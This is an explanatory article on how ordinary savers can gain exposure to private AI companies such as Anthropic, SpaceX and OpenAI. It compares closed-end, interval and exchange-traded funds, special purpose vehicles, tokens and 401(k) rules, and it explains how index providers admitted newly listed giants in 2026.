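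Sheila Bair, who ran the US bank deposit insurer during the 2008 crisis, wants a stricter test. In a column republished by her speakers' agency, WWSG, she writes that over 40 million households now qualify. That would be about 30% of American households, which looks too high. A recent SEC survey found that 12.6% of individuals qualify, mostly because of their net worth (Ervine, 2026, *Office of Investor Advocate Report Addresses Ownership of Private Market Securities*).

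Only 4.3% of the people who qualified said they owned any private securities, compared with 1.1% of those who did not qualify. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, but passing the test evidently leads few people to invest in a private company. Those who pass still have to hear about a deal, have money they can tie up for years, and find a company that will accept it.

A wealth test is also a crude measure of understanding, because a lottery winner can pass it and a badly paid economist can't. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 302 to 123 for a bill that would also count education and experience, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*. In September 2026 the SEC asked for comments on admitting anyone who passes an exam (SEC, 2026). *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets* (Hunter,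 2026) describes an exam of about 75 multiple-choice questions, open to any adult for around $100.

A teacher who passed the exam could still lose her savings on one start-up. An SEC advisory panel called the current all-or-nothing test flawed but opposed giving unsophisticated investors full access, according to Financial Planning's *SEC advisory panel resists push to update investor criteria*. A diversified fund would be an obvious compromise if someone could build one that works.

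### Why an ordinary fund can hold only a little

When a saver asks for her money back, an American mutual fund has to pay her within seven days. The SEC therefore bars the fund from adding illiquid investments once they make up 15% of its assets. An investment is illiquid if the fund could not expect to sell it within seven days without moving its price much. Most exchange-traded funds face the same cap.

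Suppose a $100 million fund holds $15 million of private shares and $85 million of listed ones. If savers withdraw $40 million, the manager has to sell listed shares, and private shares then make up 25% of what remains. After another $30 million of withdrawals, they make up half. Any saver who notices this has a reason to leave before the listed shares run out.

Something similar happened in Britain. Neil Woodford, a famous stock picker, had put much of his Equity Income fund into unlisted and rarely traded companies. Poor results and withdrawals shrank the fund from about £10 billion in 2017 to £3.7 billion in June 2019. A county council then asked for its £263 million back, and the fund's administrator stopped all withdrawals. The fund never reopened.

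### Closed-end funds on an exchange

A closed-end fund avoids forced sales because it doesn't have to buy back its shares. It raises money by selling shares, invests it and lists on a stock exchange, where a saver who wants to leave must find a buyer. The share price can move far from the net asset value (NAV), which is the value of the fund's holdings per share.

Destiny Tech100 listed in New York in March 2024 with stakes in about two dozen companies and more than a third of its money in SpaceX. Its net asset value at the end of 2023 was $4.84 a share. Within two weeks of listing, the share price briefly passed $100, more than 20 times its net asset value at the end of 2023.

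A buyer's return depends on the ratio of price to NAV on the day she buys and on the day she sells:

1 + return = (1 + growth in NAV) × (ratio when she sells ÷ ratio when she buys).

Suppose the NAV is $10, she pays $20, and she later sells at par, meaning at exactly NAV.

| Growth in NAV | Price when she sells | Return if she paid $20 | Return if she paid $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 | −50% | 0% |
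| 50% | $15 | −25% | 50% |
| 100% | $20 | 0% | 100% |
| 300% | $40 | 100% | 300% |

The fund's holdings must double before she breaks even. If they earn 15% a year and the manager charges 2.5%, doubling takes about six years.

Fundrise, known for selling property funds to small investors, listed its Innovation Fund under the symbol VCX in March 2026. The fund held Anthropic, OpenAI and Databricks, among others, and its shares soon traded at several times their net asset value. Robinhood's first venture fund listed in the same month, but its shares fell from the IPO price of $25 to close at $21 on the first day. That fund owned stakes in companies such as Databricks, Revolut and Ramp, but not in SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic. Buyers seem to have paid extra for a few famous companies rather than for private companies in general.

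A premium makes some sense while a fund is the only way for a saver to own a company. Funds stopped being the only way to own SpaceX and Anthropic when the two companies listed in 2026. Shortly before Anthropic began trading, VCX was down 8.6% and Destiny 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026).

Destiny had by then fallen to a discount. An investor's post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026), put its price that morning at $24.26, 35% below NAV, which implies a NAV of about $37 a share. If the post is right, NAV per share had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2023, yet a saver who paid $100 a share in April 2024 had lost 76% of her money. Part of the growth may have come from the fund's sales of new shares, since selling shares above NAV raises NAV per share for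 existing owners at the new buyers' expense.

The same post listed the fund's assets as 21% Anthropic, 13% OpenAI, 8% SpaceX, 18% in 30 other start-ups and 40% cash. A buyer therefore paid $65 for $40 of cash and $60 of company shares, which meant paying $25 for the shares, 58% below their stated value. This was not necessarily a bargain, because the stated values may have been wrong and early investors usually have to wait months after an IPO before they can sell.

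Some professionals were buying by then. Saba Capital bought $5.1 million of Destiny shares at $24.25 on November 24, according to the filings in Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading*. Saba is a hedge fund known for buying closed-end funds at a discount and pressing their managers to close the gap. Anthropic closed that day at $81.91, below its offer price, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The filings also show that Destiny's chief executive had sold $14.0 million of his shares since July 2025 and bought $1.8 million.

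Closed-end funds can be cheaper and less volatile than this. In Britain they are called investment trusts, and several owned shares in Anthropic before its IPO, according to Hedgeweek's *UK retail investors already own Anthropic, through investment trusts*. Scottish Mortgage, one of the largest British trusts, first bought SpaceX shares in 2018. It charges about 0.3% a year and keeps most of its money in listed companies.

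### Funds that buy back shares on a schedule

The ARK Venture Fund opened in 2022 with a minimum investment of $500 and has held SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is an interval fund, which means it offers to buy back some of its shares at fixed intervals. Savers buy and sell at net asset value (NAV), so nobody pays a premium, but the fund normally buys back only about 5% of its shares each quarter.

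If savers who own 20% of the fund all ask to leave at once, each gets 25% of her money at the first quarterly offer. It takes five offers to pay them all in full. Making savers wait protects the fund from Woodford's problem, but they are most likely to want to leave in a crisis. NAV is also only an estimate, and when it is out of date, some savers gain at others' expense.

The SEC has proposed letting interval funds buy back shares monthly, according to *SEC floats CFP route to accredited investor status* (Almazora, 2026). Savers could cash out sooner, but the fund would have to keep more cash or listed shares. Another proposal would let managers of funds open to the public take a share of the profits. That might attract better venture managers, though savers would also pay their fees.

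FitzGerald (2026) reports in *Record Money Is Pouring Into the ETFs That Own Anthropic* that BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, wants approval for an interval fund that trades on an exchange. Savers could then sell their shares to other investors on any trading day. Bair expects exchange-traded private funds to fall to steep discounts to NAV in a panic, because investors would not know what the holdings were worth. Regular buybacks at NAV should limit the discount, but only for savers whose shares the fund accepts.

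### Exchange-traded funds with a small private holding

KraneShares AGIX, an exchange-traded fund of AI companies, holds mostly listed shares and bought a small stake in Anthropic in early 2025. When its price differs from NAV, large brokers can profit by exchanging blocks of its shares for the fund's assets or their value in cash. This keeps the price close to NAV, so savers avoid the large premiums that Destiny's buyers paid.

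But the private stake doesn't grow when new savers arrive. Suppose a $100 million fund has $4 million in a private company, and another $100 million comes in. Unless the manager can buy more of the company, its weight falls from 4% to 2%. If the company then triples in value, the fund gains $8 million, which is 4% for every saver. Without the new money, the original savers would have gained 8%. According to FitzGerald, record sums were flowing into funds that owned Anthropic shares just before its IPO, so earlier investors in those funds probably gave up some of the gain this way.

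Fees also differ widely between these funds. The last column of the table shows how much less a saver would have after 20 years in each fund than in an index fund charging 0.05%, if both earned 7% a year before fees. Some of the funds have other expenses on top of these fees.

| Fund | Yearly fee | Shortfall after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| ARK Venture Fund | 2.75% | 40% |
| Destiny Tech100 | 2.5% | 37% |
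| Robinhood's venture fund | 2% | 31% |
| Fundrise's fund (before listing) | 1.85% | 29% |
| KraneShares AGIX | about 1% | 16% |
| Scottish Mortgage | about 0.3% | 5% |

ARK's fund would have to beat the index by 2.7 percentage points a year to make up for its fee. The average venture fund only matched the S&P 500 over the past decade.

### Special purpose vehicles and tokens

Most special purpose vehicles, which are shell companies that each hold one start-up's shares, accept only accredited investors. Ordinary savers can still own part of one indirectly through Destiny, which has held some of its stakes this way. Fees add up when one vehicle invests through another.

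Suppose one vehicle invests through another, and each takes 5% of the money at the start and 20% of the profit. An investor puts $10,000 into the outer vehicle. It passes $9,500 to the inner one, which buys $9,025 of shares. The shares triple to $27,075. The inner vehicle takes $3,515 of the profit and the outer one takes $2,712, leaving the investor with about $20,850. She gains about $10,850, compared with $20,000 if she had owned the shares directly.

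She also depends on every manager in the chain to be honest and on the start-up to recognise the sale. If either fails, she may own a claim on a shell company that owns nothing.

A token is a digital record that people can trade on a blockchain, and it gives its owner only what the issuer has promised. In June 2025 Robinhood gave some European customers tokens that tracked the value of OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI said that the tokens were not equity in the company and that it had not approved them. Robinhood backed the OpenAI token with a stake in a special purpose vehicle, but customers had only a contract with Robinhood.

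Republic, an American investment site, offered a SpaceX token that was legally a loan to Republic, with a payout linked to SpaceX's value. A saver could therefore lose her money if Republic failed, even if SpaceX succeeded. Tokens make it easy to trade a claim on a private company, but they don't make the company's own shares easier to buy.

### Private assets in retirement plans

Far more money could reach private companies through workplace retirement plans. Americans had $10.8 trillion in 401(k) accounts in June 2026. *Trump's Christmas gift to private equity* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of 401(k) money was in alternative assets in 2024. These include private companies, private loans and cryptocurrency. Plans could legally hold these assets, but employers have a legal duty to choose a plan's funds prudently, and most didn't want to risk a lawsuit over an expensive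 fund that is hard to value.

The Labor Department has tightened and then loosened its advice on private equity in retirement plans since 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026). In 2020 the department accepted that a plan could offer a diversified fund that held some private equity. In 2021 it cautioned against applying that advice widely. On August 7, 2025, President Trump ordered the department to clarify how plans could offer alternative assets, and five days later the department withdrew its 2021 caution.

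The department issued its final rule on December 8, 2026. The rule requires an employer to weigh performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, complexity and a suitable benchmark. According to Almazora (2026, *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments*), an employer that reaches a reasonable judgement and acts on it has met its duty, and courts should defer to its choice. The rule takes effect 65 days after publication, probably in mid-February 2027.

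More than 47,000 people and organisations commented on the draft. Bloomberg reported that nearly 12,000 of the supportive comments may have been fake, and three senior members of Congress asked for an investigation.

The rule changes less than it seems to, because courts already judged employers mainly by how they chose investments. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) cites a lawsuit over Intel's retirement funds, which held hedge funds and private equity. An appeals court sided with Intel, and in January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review the case. *Industry voices back DOL's finalized 401(k) private markets rule* (Randall, 2026) reports that even supporters of the new rule warn employers that following it will take real work.

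Few workers will choose private assets themselves. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling expects these assets to reach workers through target-date funds, the age-based mixes of shares and bonds that most plans use as their default. An official told CNBC that several managers are considering putting 5% to 15% of such funds into private markets, according to The Rupture Brief's *Labor Department Shields 401(k) Sponsors That Add Private Equity and Crypto* (2026). The official thought this would add 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points to the funds' yearly cost.

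That estimate assumes that private assets cost only about one percentage point a year more than the rest of the fund. Legum and colleagues cite average fees of 3.16% for private funds sold to individuals and 0.29% for target-date mutual funds. At those fees, the extra cost would be 0.14 to 0.43 percentage points. Large plans can bargain for lower fees, so the actual cost is probably between these two cases.

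The department expects $240 billion a year to flow into target-date funds that hold alternatives. If those funds put 5% to 15% of it into private markets, that would be $12 billion to $36 billion a year. Much of that would probably go into loans and mature companies, so a worker might own very little of the next AI startup to grow as Anthropic has.

### The industry and its critics

In *Private equity is being villainized in the retirement debate* (2025), Will Dunham, who heads the private equity industry's lobbying group, argues that teachers and police officers already own private equity through their pension funds, so other workers should have the same choice. He says private equity has beaten the S&P 500 by 3 percentage points a year over ten years, after fees, whereas Cambridge Associates' ten-year figures show a near tie.

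Even if Dunham is right, the gain for a typical saver is modest. Putting 10% of the median retirement balance of $106,000 into private assets means investing $10,600, and an extra 3 percentage points of return on that would add about $320 a year. If private assets only match the market before fees, the saver loses about $106 a year at the official's estimate of the cost, or $304 at the average fees that Legum and colleagues cite.

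ICI's president, Eric Pan, cites research by his organisation in which saving for 40 years with 20% in private markets led to a materially higher median balance. The result depends on the private-market returns that the researchers assume, and the 20% allocation is larger than the 5% to 15% that managers are considering.

Bair thinks the funds are turning to small savers because institutions are cutting back. She argues that investors earn a higher return for locking up their money for ten years, so funds that promise earlier withdrawals will have to give up some of that return. In Chicago Booth Review's *Trump’s Great Private Equity Bailout* (2025), the journalist Bethany McLean says that since 2018 private equity investors have paid in about $1.5 trillion more than they have received. Managers who can't sell the companies in their funds have an interest in finding new buyers.

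Small savers may also get the worst investments. In Inquirer's *The gilded age of private equity for the masses*, Morningstar strategist Amy Arnott quotes William Bernstein as saying that early private equity investors got "the filet mignon and the lobster tails" and that the big retail fund companies will end up with "tuna noodle casserole". Managers have little reason to share their best deals with a retail fund when pension funds and endowments already want them.

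The critics' point about withdrawals is weaker for funds in retirement plans than for other funds. Most workers pay in every month and leave the money alone for decades, and a target-date fund can meet ordinary withdrawals by selling listed shares. A small holding of private company shares at a low fee would probably do little harm. But an employer can move its whole plan to another manager at once, and the fund would then have to hand over or sell assets that nobody can value exactly.

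### Is any of them an index fund?

In November 2026, Destiny Tech100 held 33 companies, not the 100 its name suggests, and a large amount of cash. Its managers chose the companies themselves instead of following an index, and the weights differed greatly from the market's. Anthropic made up 21% of the fund, but at its IPO price it was worth about 2% of the American stock market.

A saver could in theory fill the gap by adding a little of such a fund to an index fund. When private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, a saver with $10,000 in listed American shares needed about $55 of Anthropic to hold it in proportion to its value. A closed-end fund with a fifth of its money in Anthropic would have given her that for $275 at NAV. At twice NAV, she would have paid $550 and lost $275 if the premium vanished. Anthropic's rise to its IPO price would have earned her at most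 $160, so the fund's other companies would have had to make up the rest of that loss.

AGIX comes closer on price. It began by following an index of listed AI companies, but its Anthropic stake depends on what its managers could buy, and the stake's share of the fund changes as savers deposit and withdraw money. The ARK, Fundrise and Robinhood funds also rely on managers to choose companies and gain access to deals. All these funds are active in Sharpe's sense.

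A target-date fund could come closest, if its managers kept the private holdings small and their fees low. Dan Rasmussen, an investor and critic of private equity, told the Chicago Booth podcast that companies owned by private equity funds were worth about $2.4 trillion, compared with $50 trillion for the S&P 500. An investor who weighted companies by value would hold about 4% of her American shares in these private companies. Managers who put 15% of a fund into private companies would be betting that they will beat listed ones, and someone would still have to choose which companies to buy.

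## How SpaceX and Anthropic entered the indexes after listing

SpaceX began trading on June 12, 2026 and Anthropic on November 19. Ordinary index funds could then buy their shares on the stock exchange, without the premiums and high fees of the funds that had offered exposure to the companies earlier. But index funds wait before buying a newly listed company, and at first they buy far less than its size would suggest. The index's rules determine how long they wait and how much they buy. Several index providers changed those rules in 2026 because companies worth around a trillion dollars were about to list.

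### From the offer to the fund

A new listing reaches an index fund in six steps.

1. **Offer.** The company sells shares at a fixed price. Anthropic sold 980 million at $83 each, for about $81 billion. Index funds normally take no part, because their index doesn't include the company yet.
2. **Eligibility.** Once the shares have traded for a few days, the index provider checks the company's size and how many of its shares the public can buy.
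3. **Weight.** Most providers count only the free float, the shares that outside investors can trade. They leave out shares under lock-up and those that founders or strategic investors hold for the long term.
4. **First purchase.** The provider announces an entry date in advance. Funds buy around the close of trading just before it and pay by selling a little of everything else they own.
5. **End of the lock-up.** Insiders become free to sell, most commonly after 180 days in the United States, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026). Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Restrictions on up to 303 million shares expire on December 15 and others over 12 months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post on his technology blog.
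6. **Rising weight.** At a later review, the provider adds the released shares to the float, and funds buy more.

A fund that owns a thousandth of the market therefore owns a thousandth of each company's free float, not of the whole company. It would have bought 980,000 Anthropic shares at first. Once its index counts the shares released in December, it would buy up to 303,000 more at the price at that time. A rise in the share price alone wouldn't require the fund to trade.

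### How long the funds wait

The table draws on Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), which compares six index providers, and on the rules that FTSE Russell, Nasdaq and S&P publish.

| Index | When a very large new listing can enter | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar US indexes (formerly CRSP) | After the 5th trading day | At least the size of a small-cap stock |
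| FTSE Global All Cap | After the 5th trading day | Large enough for fast entry |
| Russell 1000 and 3000 | After the 5th trading day, or at a scheduled review if one is close | Float worth about $18 billion or more; 5% of shares and votes in public hands, at once or within 12 months as lock-ups end |
| S&P Total Market | About the 5th trading day | 10% float, or a float worth at least a tenth of the 100th-largest American company |
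| MSCI | After about the 10th trading day | Large enough for fast entry |
| Nasdaq-100 | After the 15th trading day, or around a scheduled review if one is close | Nasdaq-listed and not a financial company; total value among the 40 largest in the index; no minimum float |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months | 10% float; a profit in the latest quarter and over the last four combined; approval by S&P's committee |

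Some of these waits used to be much longer. Until 2012, companies had to trade for two years before joining the Nasdaq-100, and after that for three months, according to Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market*. The 15-day route opened on May 1, 2026. FTSE Russell had added new companies to the Russell indexes once a quarter since 2004, and switched to a five-day wait on May 26. Yoshimoto and McCarthy, who work for FTSE Russell, write in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* that the expected listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the firm to consult on the change. They add that FTSE's main British index has had a fast route since 1984.

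Nasdaq also had a commercial reason. A company must list on Nasdaq's exchange to join the Nasdaq-100, and Parekh cites reports that SpaceX made early entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. S&P doesn't run a stock exchange, so it wasn't competing for the listing.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | June 12, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
| Size of the offer | $75 billion | $81 billion |
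| Russell 1000 | About a week later | After the close on December 11 |
| Nasdaq-100 | July 7 | December 21 |
| S&P 500, at the earliest | June 2027 | November 2027 |

SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 on July 7, the morning after its fifteenth trading day. Anthropic has to wait longer because it listed just before both providers' December reviews.

Anthropic's entry into the Russell 1000 was set for the close of trading on December 11, according to a FTSE Russell notice cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Could Qualify for Russell 1000 After Nov. 19 Debut* (2026) gives the same date. Some other published dates are in late November because they are based on the general five-day rule, but FTSE Russell's *Market Consultation* (2026) says that an entry date falling in the run-up to a scheduled review moves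 to the review itself.

The Nasdaq-100 has a similar exception. Under its rulebook, Nasdaq (2026) ranks a new company by size on the company's seventh trading day. For Anthropic that was November 30, the cutoff for the annual review, so it joins on December 21 with the review's other changes. Without the review, it would have joined on December 11. If it had listed a day later, it would have missed the cutoff and waited until the last days of December. MSCI moved faster than Vanguard had expected and, by Parekh's account, brought its date forward to November 30.

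Both companies sold only a small share of their stock. The $75 billion that SpaceX sold would have been 9% of the company at private investors' late-2025 valuation of $800 billion, or 5% if the company was worth $1.5 trillion by June.

Anthropic's float is 5.4% or 7.5% of its shares, depending on which estimate of the total is used. The Associated Press reported a market value of $1.75 trillion at the first day's close, which implies about 18 billion shares and the lower float. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a value of $1.58 trillion at $121.04 a share on December 3, which implies about 13 billion shares and the higher float. The larger count probably includes employees' options and other shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The choice of count doesn't affect Anthropic's weight in a float-weighted index, which depends only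 on the shares the public can trade.

### Why the S&P 500 kept its rules

In April 2026, S&P proposed three changes that would have let very large companies into the S&P 500 sooner. New listings of any size could have qualified after six months, when a typical lock-up has ended, instead of 12. Companies at least as big as the 100th-largest in America, which was worth $112 billion at the end of 2025, would no longer have needed a 10% float or a record of profits. S&P's committee would still have chosen which eligible companies to add.

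On June 4, eight days before SpaceX listed, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three. It said that size alone should not exempt a company from the rules, and that the S&P 500 already covers most of the market. Bloomberg (2026) quoted an analyst at its research arm who was "genuinely surprised" because Nasdaq and FTSE Russell had made the opposite decision.

According to S&P's data, the S&P 500 included all 50 of the largest American companies in S&P's total-market index at the end of every year from 2009 to 2025. That record will end in 2026 because both SpaceX and Anthropic will be missing from the S&P 500.

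S&P eased the float rule for its total-market indexes, which aim to include nearly every listed company. A company with a float below 10% can now enter if the float is worth at least a tenth of the 100th-largest company's total value. Based on figures for the end of 2025, that threshold is about $11 billion. Anthropic's float was worth roughly eight times as much, so it qualifies even though its float was below 10%.

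The profit test can cost savers money. Tesla listed in 2010 at $17 a share and didn't enter the S&P 500 until December 2020, after its first full year of profitable quarters. By then its shares had risen about 200-fold, adjusted for a share split. Yoshimoto and McCarthy similarly point out that the Russell indexes included some big winners more than a decade before competing indexes did. Both examples were chosen with hindsight, and the test also kept out many companies that never became profitable.

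For now, an S&P 500 investor misses little by waiting. Based on the weights that S&P's April document estimates for floats of different sizes, the shares Anthropic sold would have made up 0.17% of the S&P 500 at the first day's closing price, or $17 of a $10,000 investment. Waiting will matter more to investors as more shares become tradable. If $1 trillion of Anthropic's shares count as float when it becomes eligible, S&P 500 funds will have to put about 1.8% of their money into the company at once, at that day's price.

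### Anthropic in a $10,000 fund

At the first day's closing price of roughly $97, the 980 million shares that Anthropic had sold were worth

980 million × $97 = $95 billion.

According to S&P's document, a company with a $100 billion float would have a weight of 0.158% in its total-market index, based on share prices at the end of March 2026. A $95 billion float would have a weight of about 0.15%. If the index counted all of Anthropic's shares, the company's weight would be 2.7%.

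| Shares counted | Value | Weight in a total-market fund | Amount in a $10,000 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the IPO | $95 billion | 0.15% | $15 |
| All | $1,750 billion | 2.7% | $270 |

The saver has one-eighteenth of what she would have if Anthropic were counted at its full size. The exact amounts depend on what the rest of the market is worth. Mondo Visione's *FTSE Russell Begins June 2026 Semi-Annual Russell US Indexes Reconstitution* (2026) values the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American index, at $75.6 trillion at the end of April. With that total, she has about $13, compared with about $226 at full size. If Anthropic has 13 billion shares instead of 18 billion, the $270 becomes about $197. Before the IPO, Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its total-market fund.

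If Anthropic's shares double before any more of them become tradable, the saver gains $15 instead of $270. Her fund has yet to buy most of the Anthropic stock that she will eventually own through it. It will buy that stock as the lock-ups expire, so the share price during that period matters much more to her than whether the fund first bought on the fifth trading day or the fifteenth.

Funds couldn't hold the full weight from the start. Suppose funds that track the whole market own a fifth of it. To own a fifth of Anthropic, they would have needed $350 billion of its shares when the public could trade only $95 billion. They would have bid up the price until someone who was allowed to sell did so. Weighting by float avoids this by giving index funds the same fraction of the available shares in every company, but it also means savers own less of any company whose insiders keep most of the shares.

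Many workplace plans offer a second fund that holds the listed companies outside the S&P 500, so some S&P 500 investors can already own Anthropic that way. Vanguard expected Anthropic to make up 0.65% to 1.3% of its version of this fund.

### How much the Nasdaq-100 funds will buy

The Nasdaq-100 weights a company by the value of all its listed shares or three times the value of its float, whichever is less. A company with a 5% float therefore enters at 15% of its listed value, and one with at least a third of its shares in public hands enters at full value.

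This rule is more conservative than the old one only for companies with a float above 10%, although Nasdaq (2026) calls it more conservative in its summary of the consultation that led to the change.

| Float | Share of listed value counted before May 2026 | Share counted since |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None (not eligible) | 15% |
| 19% | 100% | 57% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic's float is below 10%, so the old rule would have kept it out until more of its shares could trade. The change increased how much Anthropic stock index funds must buy.

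Estimates of that amount vary widely. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) takes its $6 billion figure from Investing.com and attributes $4.5 billion of it to one fund, Invesco QQQ. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $4.6 billion. JPMorgan analyst Min Moon estimates more than $12 billion, according to 金融界's Chinese news article *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026).

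An example in Nasdaq's FAQ (2026) allows a rough check. In March 2026, a company that the index counted at $180 billion would have had a weight of about 1%. At $121.04 a share, Anthropic's float is worth $119 billion, and three times that is $356 billion, which would give it a weight of about 2%. Index funds would then buy $12 billion of shares if they held $600 billion in total, as in Nasdaq's example, or $16 billion if they held the $800 billion that Inquisitr reports.

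If the float counted once instead of three times, funds with $800 billion would buy only $5.3 billion of stock, so the lower estimates may have left out the factor of three or assumed a lower share price. Moon's figure fits the published rule better, but this check is rough because share prices have moved since March and the December review recalculates every company's weight.

A saver with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would own about $200 of Anthropic, compared with about $19 in a total-market fund at the same share price. The Nasdaq-100 holds fewer companies and counts more of Anthropic's shares, so its investors have much more to lose if Anthropic is overpriced when it enters.

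### Do index funds overpay?

Many small investors objected to Nasdaq's new rules. *Letter Type C*, a form letter that members of the public sent to the SEC, says the changes can force retirement savers to buy scarce shares of huge, newly listed companies before the market has settled on a price. *Letter Type B*, another form letter, defends the old three-month wait for the same reason. Parekh compares index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras.

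The critics are right that an index fund buys whatever the price. But at least in the first purchase, the funds buy mainly from investors who got shares in the IPO or bought soon afterwards, rather than from insiders, because a lock-up prevents most insiders from selling. Some of those investors bought in order to resell to index funds.

Insiders can sell to index funds later. Suppose again that float-weighted funds own a fifth of the market. When their indexes count another 303 million Anthropic shares as float, these funds must buy about 61 million of them, worth $7.3 billion at $121.04 a share. The funds have to buy even if insiders are selling because the price seems too high.

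Yet the end of a lock-up also increases the supply of shares. The 303 million shares that insiders may sell from December 15 are worth about $37 billion, three times Moon's estimate of what Nasdaq-100 funds will need to buy six days later. If holders sell a third of them, there will be enough for all those funds. The newly unlocked shares won't raise Anthropic's initial weight in the Nasdaq-100, because Nasdaq doesn't count shares until their lock-up has ended. It could next count them at its March 2027 review.

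#### Price jumps when a stock joins an index

If index funds push prices up, a stock should rise when it is about to enter an index and fall back afterwards. In "The Disappearing Index Effect", the economists Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that stocks joining the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% relative to the market in the 1990s, but by less than 1% in the 2010s, although index funds had grown enormously. Traders had become better at predicting which stocks would be added and having shares ready to sell. Many of the added companies also came from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index were selling the shares that S&P 500 funds were buying.

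The second reason doesn't apply to a new listing, which no index fund yet owns. The amounts are also large compared with the float. The investment bank Berenberg expected funds tracking all the major indexes to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic stock in its first month, according to Business Standard. That is 23% of the money raised in the IPO. The research firm Intropic put the figure at 29% of the shares sold. The average effect for the S&P 500 may therefore understate the effect on Anthropic.

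Anthropic's share price so far offers little evidence on whether joining an index raises a stock's price. Parekh reports that the shares rose 8% on December 3 on news that they would join the Nasdaq-100. But under Nasdaq's rules, the announcement would have come after trading closed that day, and Business Standard had worked out more than two weeks earlier that the shares would join on December 21. The shares had also been recovering for several days from a wider fall in AI stocks.

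#### Returns after an IPO

A more serious worry is that new listings are often poor investments. In "The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings" (1991), Jay Ritter followed 1,526 American companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. Investors who bought at the first day's closing price and held for three years earned 34% on average, compared with 62% on similar companies that were already listed, which left them with 17% less money.

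Most of those companies were tiny compared with SpaceX or Anthropic. Ritter's later figures show a much smaller shortfall among companies that already had large sales when they listed. The economists Alon Brav and Paul Gompers found in 1997 that companies backed by venture capital had not done significantly worse than comparable stocks. There have been too few trillion-dollar IPOs to know how they usually turn out.

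A short wait can protect a fund from the excitement of the first day, though the result depends on luck. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, according to Faisal, and had fallen 27%, to $81.91, by November 24. A fund that bought at the close of the fifth trading day, November 25, paid less than the IPO price. If the Nasdaq-100 funds buy at around $121, they will pay 46% more than the IPO price, and the funds that bought earlier, which critics would call hasty, will have got the better price.

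#### The providers' replies

Nasdaq answers that funds tracking its index could never need more shares than the public can trade. In its example, a company worth $1 trillion has a 6% float, worth $60 billion, and index funds buy $6 billion of it, or a tenth. That rules out an outright shortage, but a tenth of the float is still a lot for one group of buyers to want at the same time. Because of the factor of three, it is also three times the fraction they would own of a company whose shares all trade freely. Nasdaq first proposed a factor of five and reduced it after the consultation.

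Vanguard argues that fast entry is not new, because the indexes behind several of its funds have long admitted companies of all sizes within five trading days. It also says that a small initial weight limits the harm from a bad price, and that an index should "let markets, not hype, settle the outcomes". FTSE Russell says that waiting five days avoids the most volatile trading and that faster entry makes an index more representative. It reports that some firms it consulted thought quarterly additions already made indexes representative enough. These companies all earn fees from indexing, but the arithmetic supports Vanguard's point about small weights.

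If fund buying pushed Anthropic's price 10% too high and the excess then disappeared, a saver with $10,000 in a total-market fund would lose less than $2. In a Nasdaq-100 fund, she would lose about $18, more than three years of fees at 0.05%. If Anthropic instead trailed the market by 17% over three years, as Ritter's companies trailed their peers, she would lose about $3 in the total-market fund or $34 in the Nasdaq-100 fund. The critics have a reasonable case against the factor of three, which makes funds buy more of a company when few of its shares are available, but a much weaker case against fast entry at a float-adjusted weight.

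### AI companies that are still private

OpenAI is the largest AI developer not yet listed on a stock exchange. Parekh expects its IPO in 2027. Until then, American index funds can own it only indirectly, mainly through Microsoft. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of SpaceX before SpaceX listed, so a fund that holds SpaceX also owns xAI. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Meta has its own AI laboratory.

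Several smaller companies were also private at the start of 2026. They included Databricks, which sells data and AI software; the French developer Mistral; the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI; and Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two American start-ups founded by former OpenAI executives. Two of DeepSeek's Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong that January.

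If OpenAI lists at a $1 trillion valuation and sells 5% of its shares, it will make up about 0.08% of a total-market fund on S&P's scale, or $8 of a $10,000 holding. If it lists in 2027, it could not join the S&P 500 before 2028 and would first have to report a profit.

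## Public funds that would own shares for everyone

Index funds do nothing for people who have no money to invest, however quickly the funds buy shares in AI developers. A policy called universal basic capital would give everyone an ownership stake in companies. A government could buy the shares with tax money or require companies to hand them over as a tax. If it bought them, it would face the same obstacles in private markets as an index fund, most of which it would avoid by taking shares as a tax.

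### Buying shares with tax money

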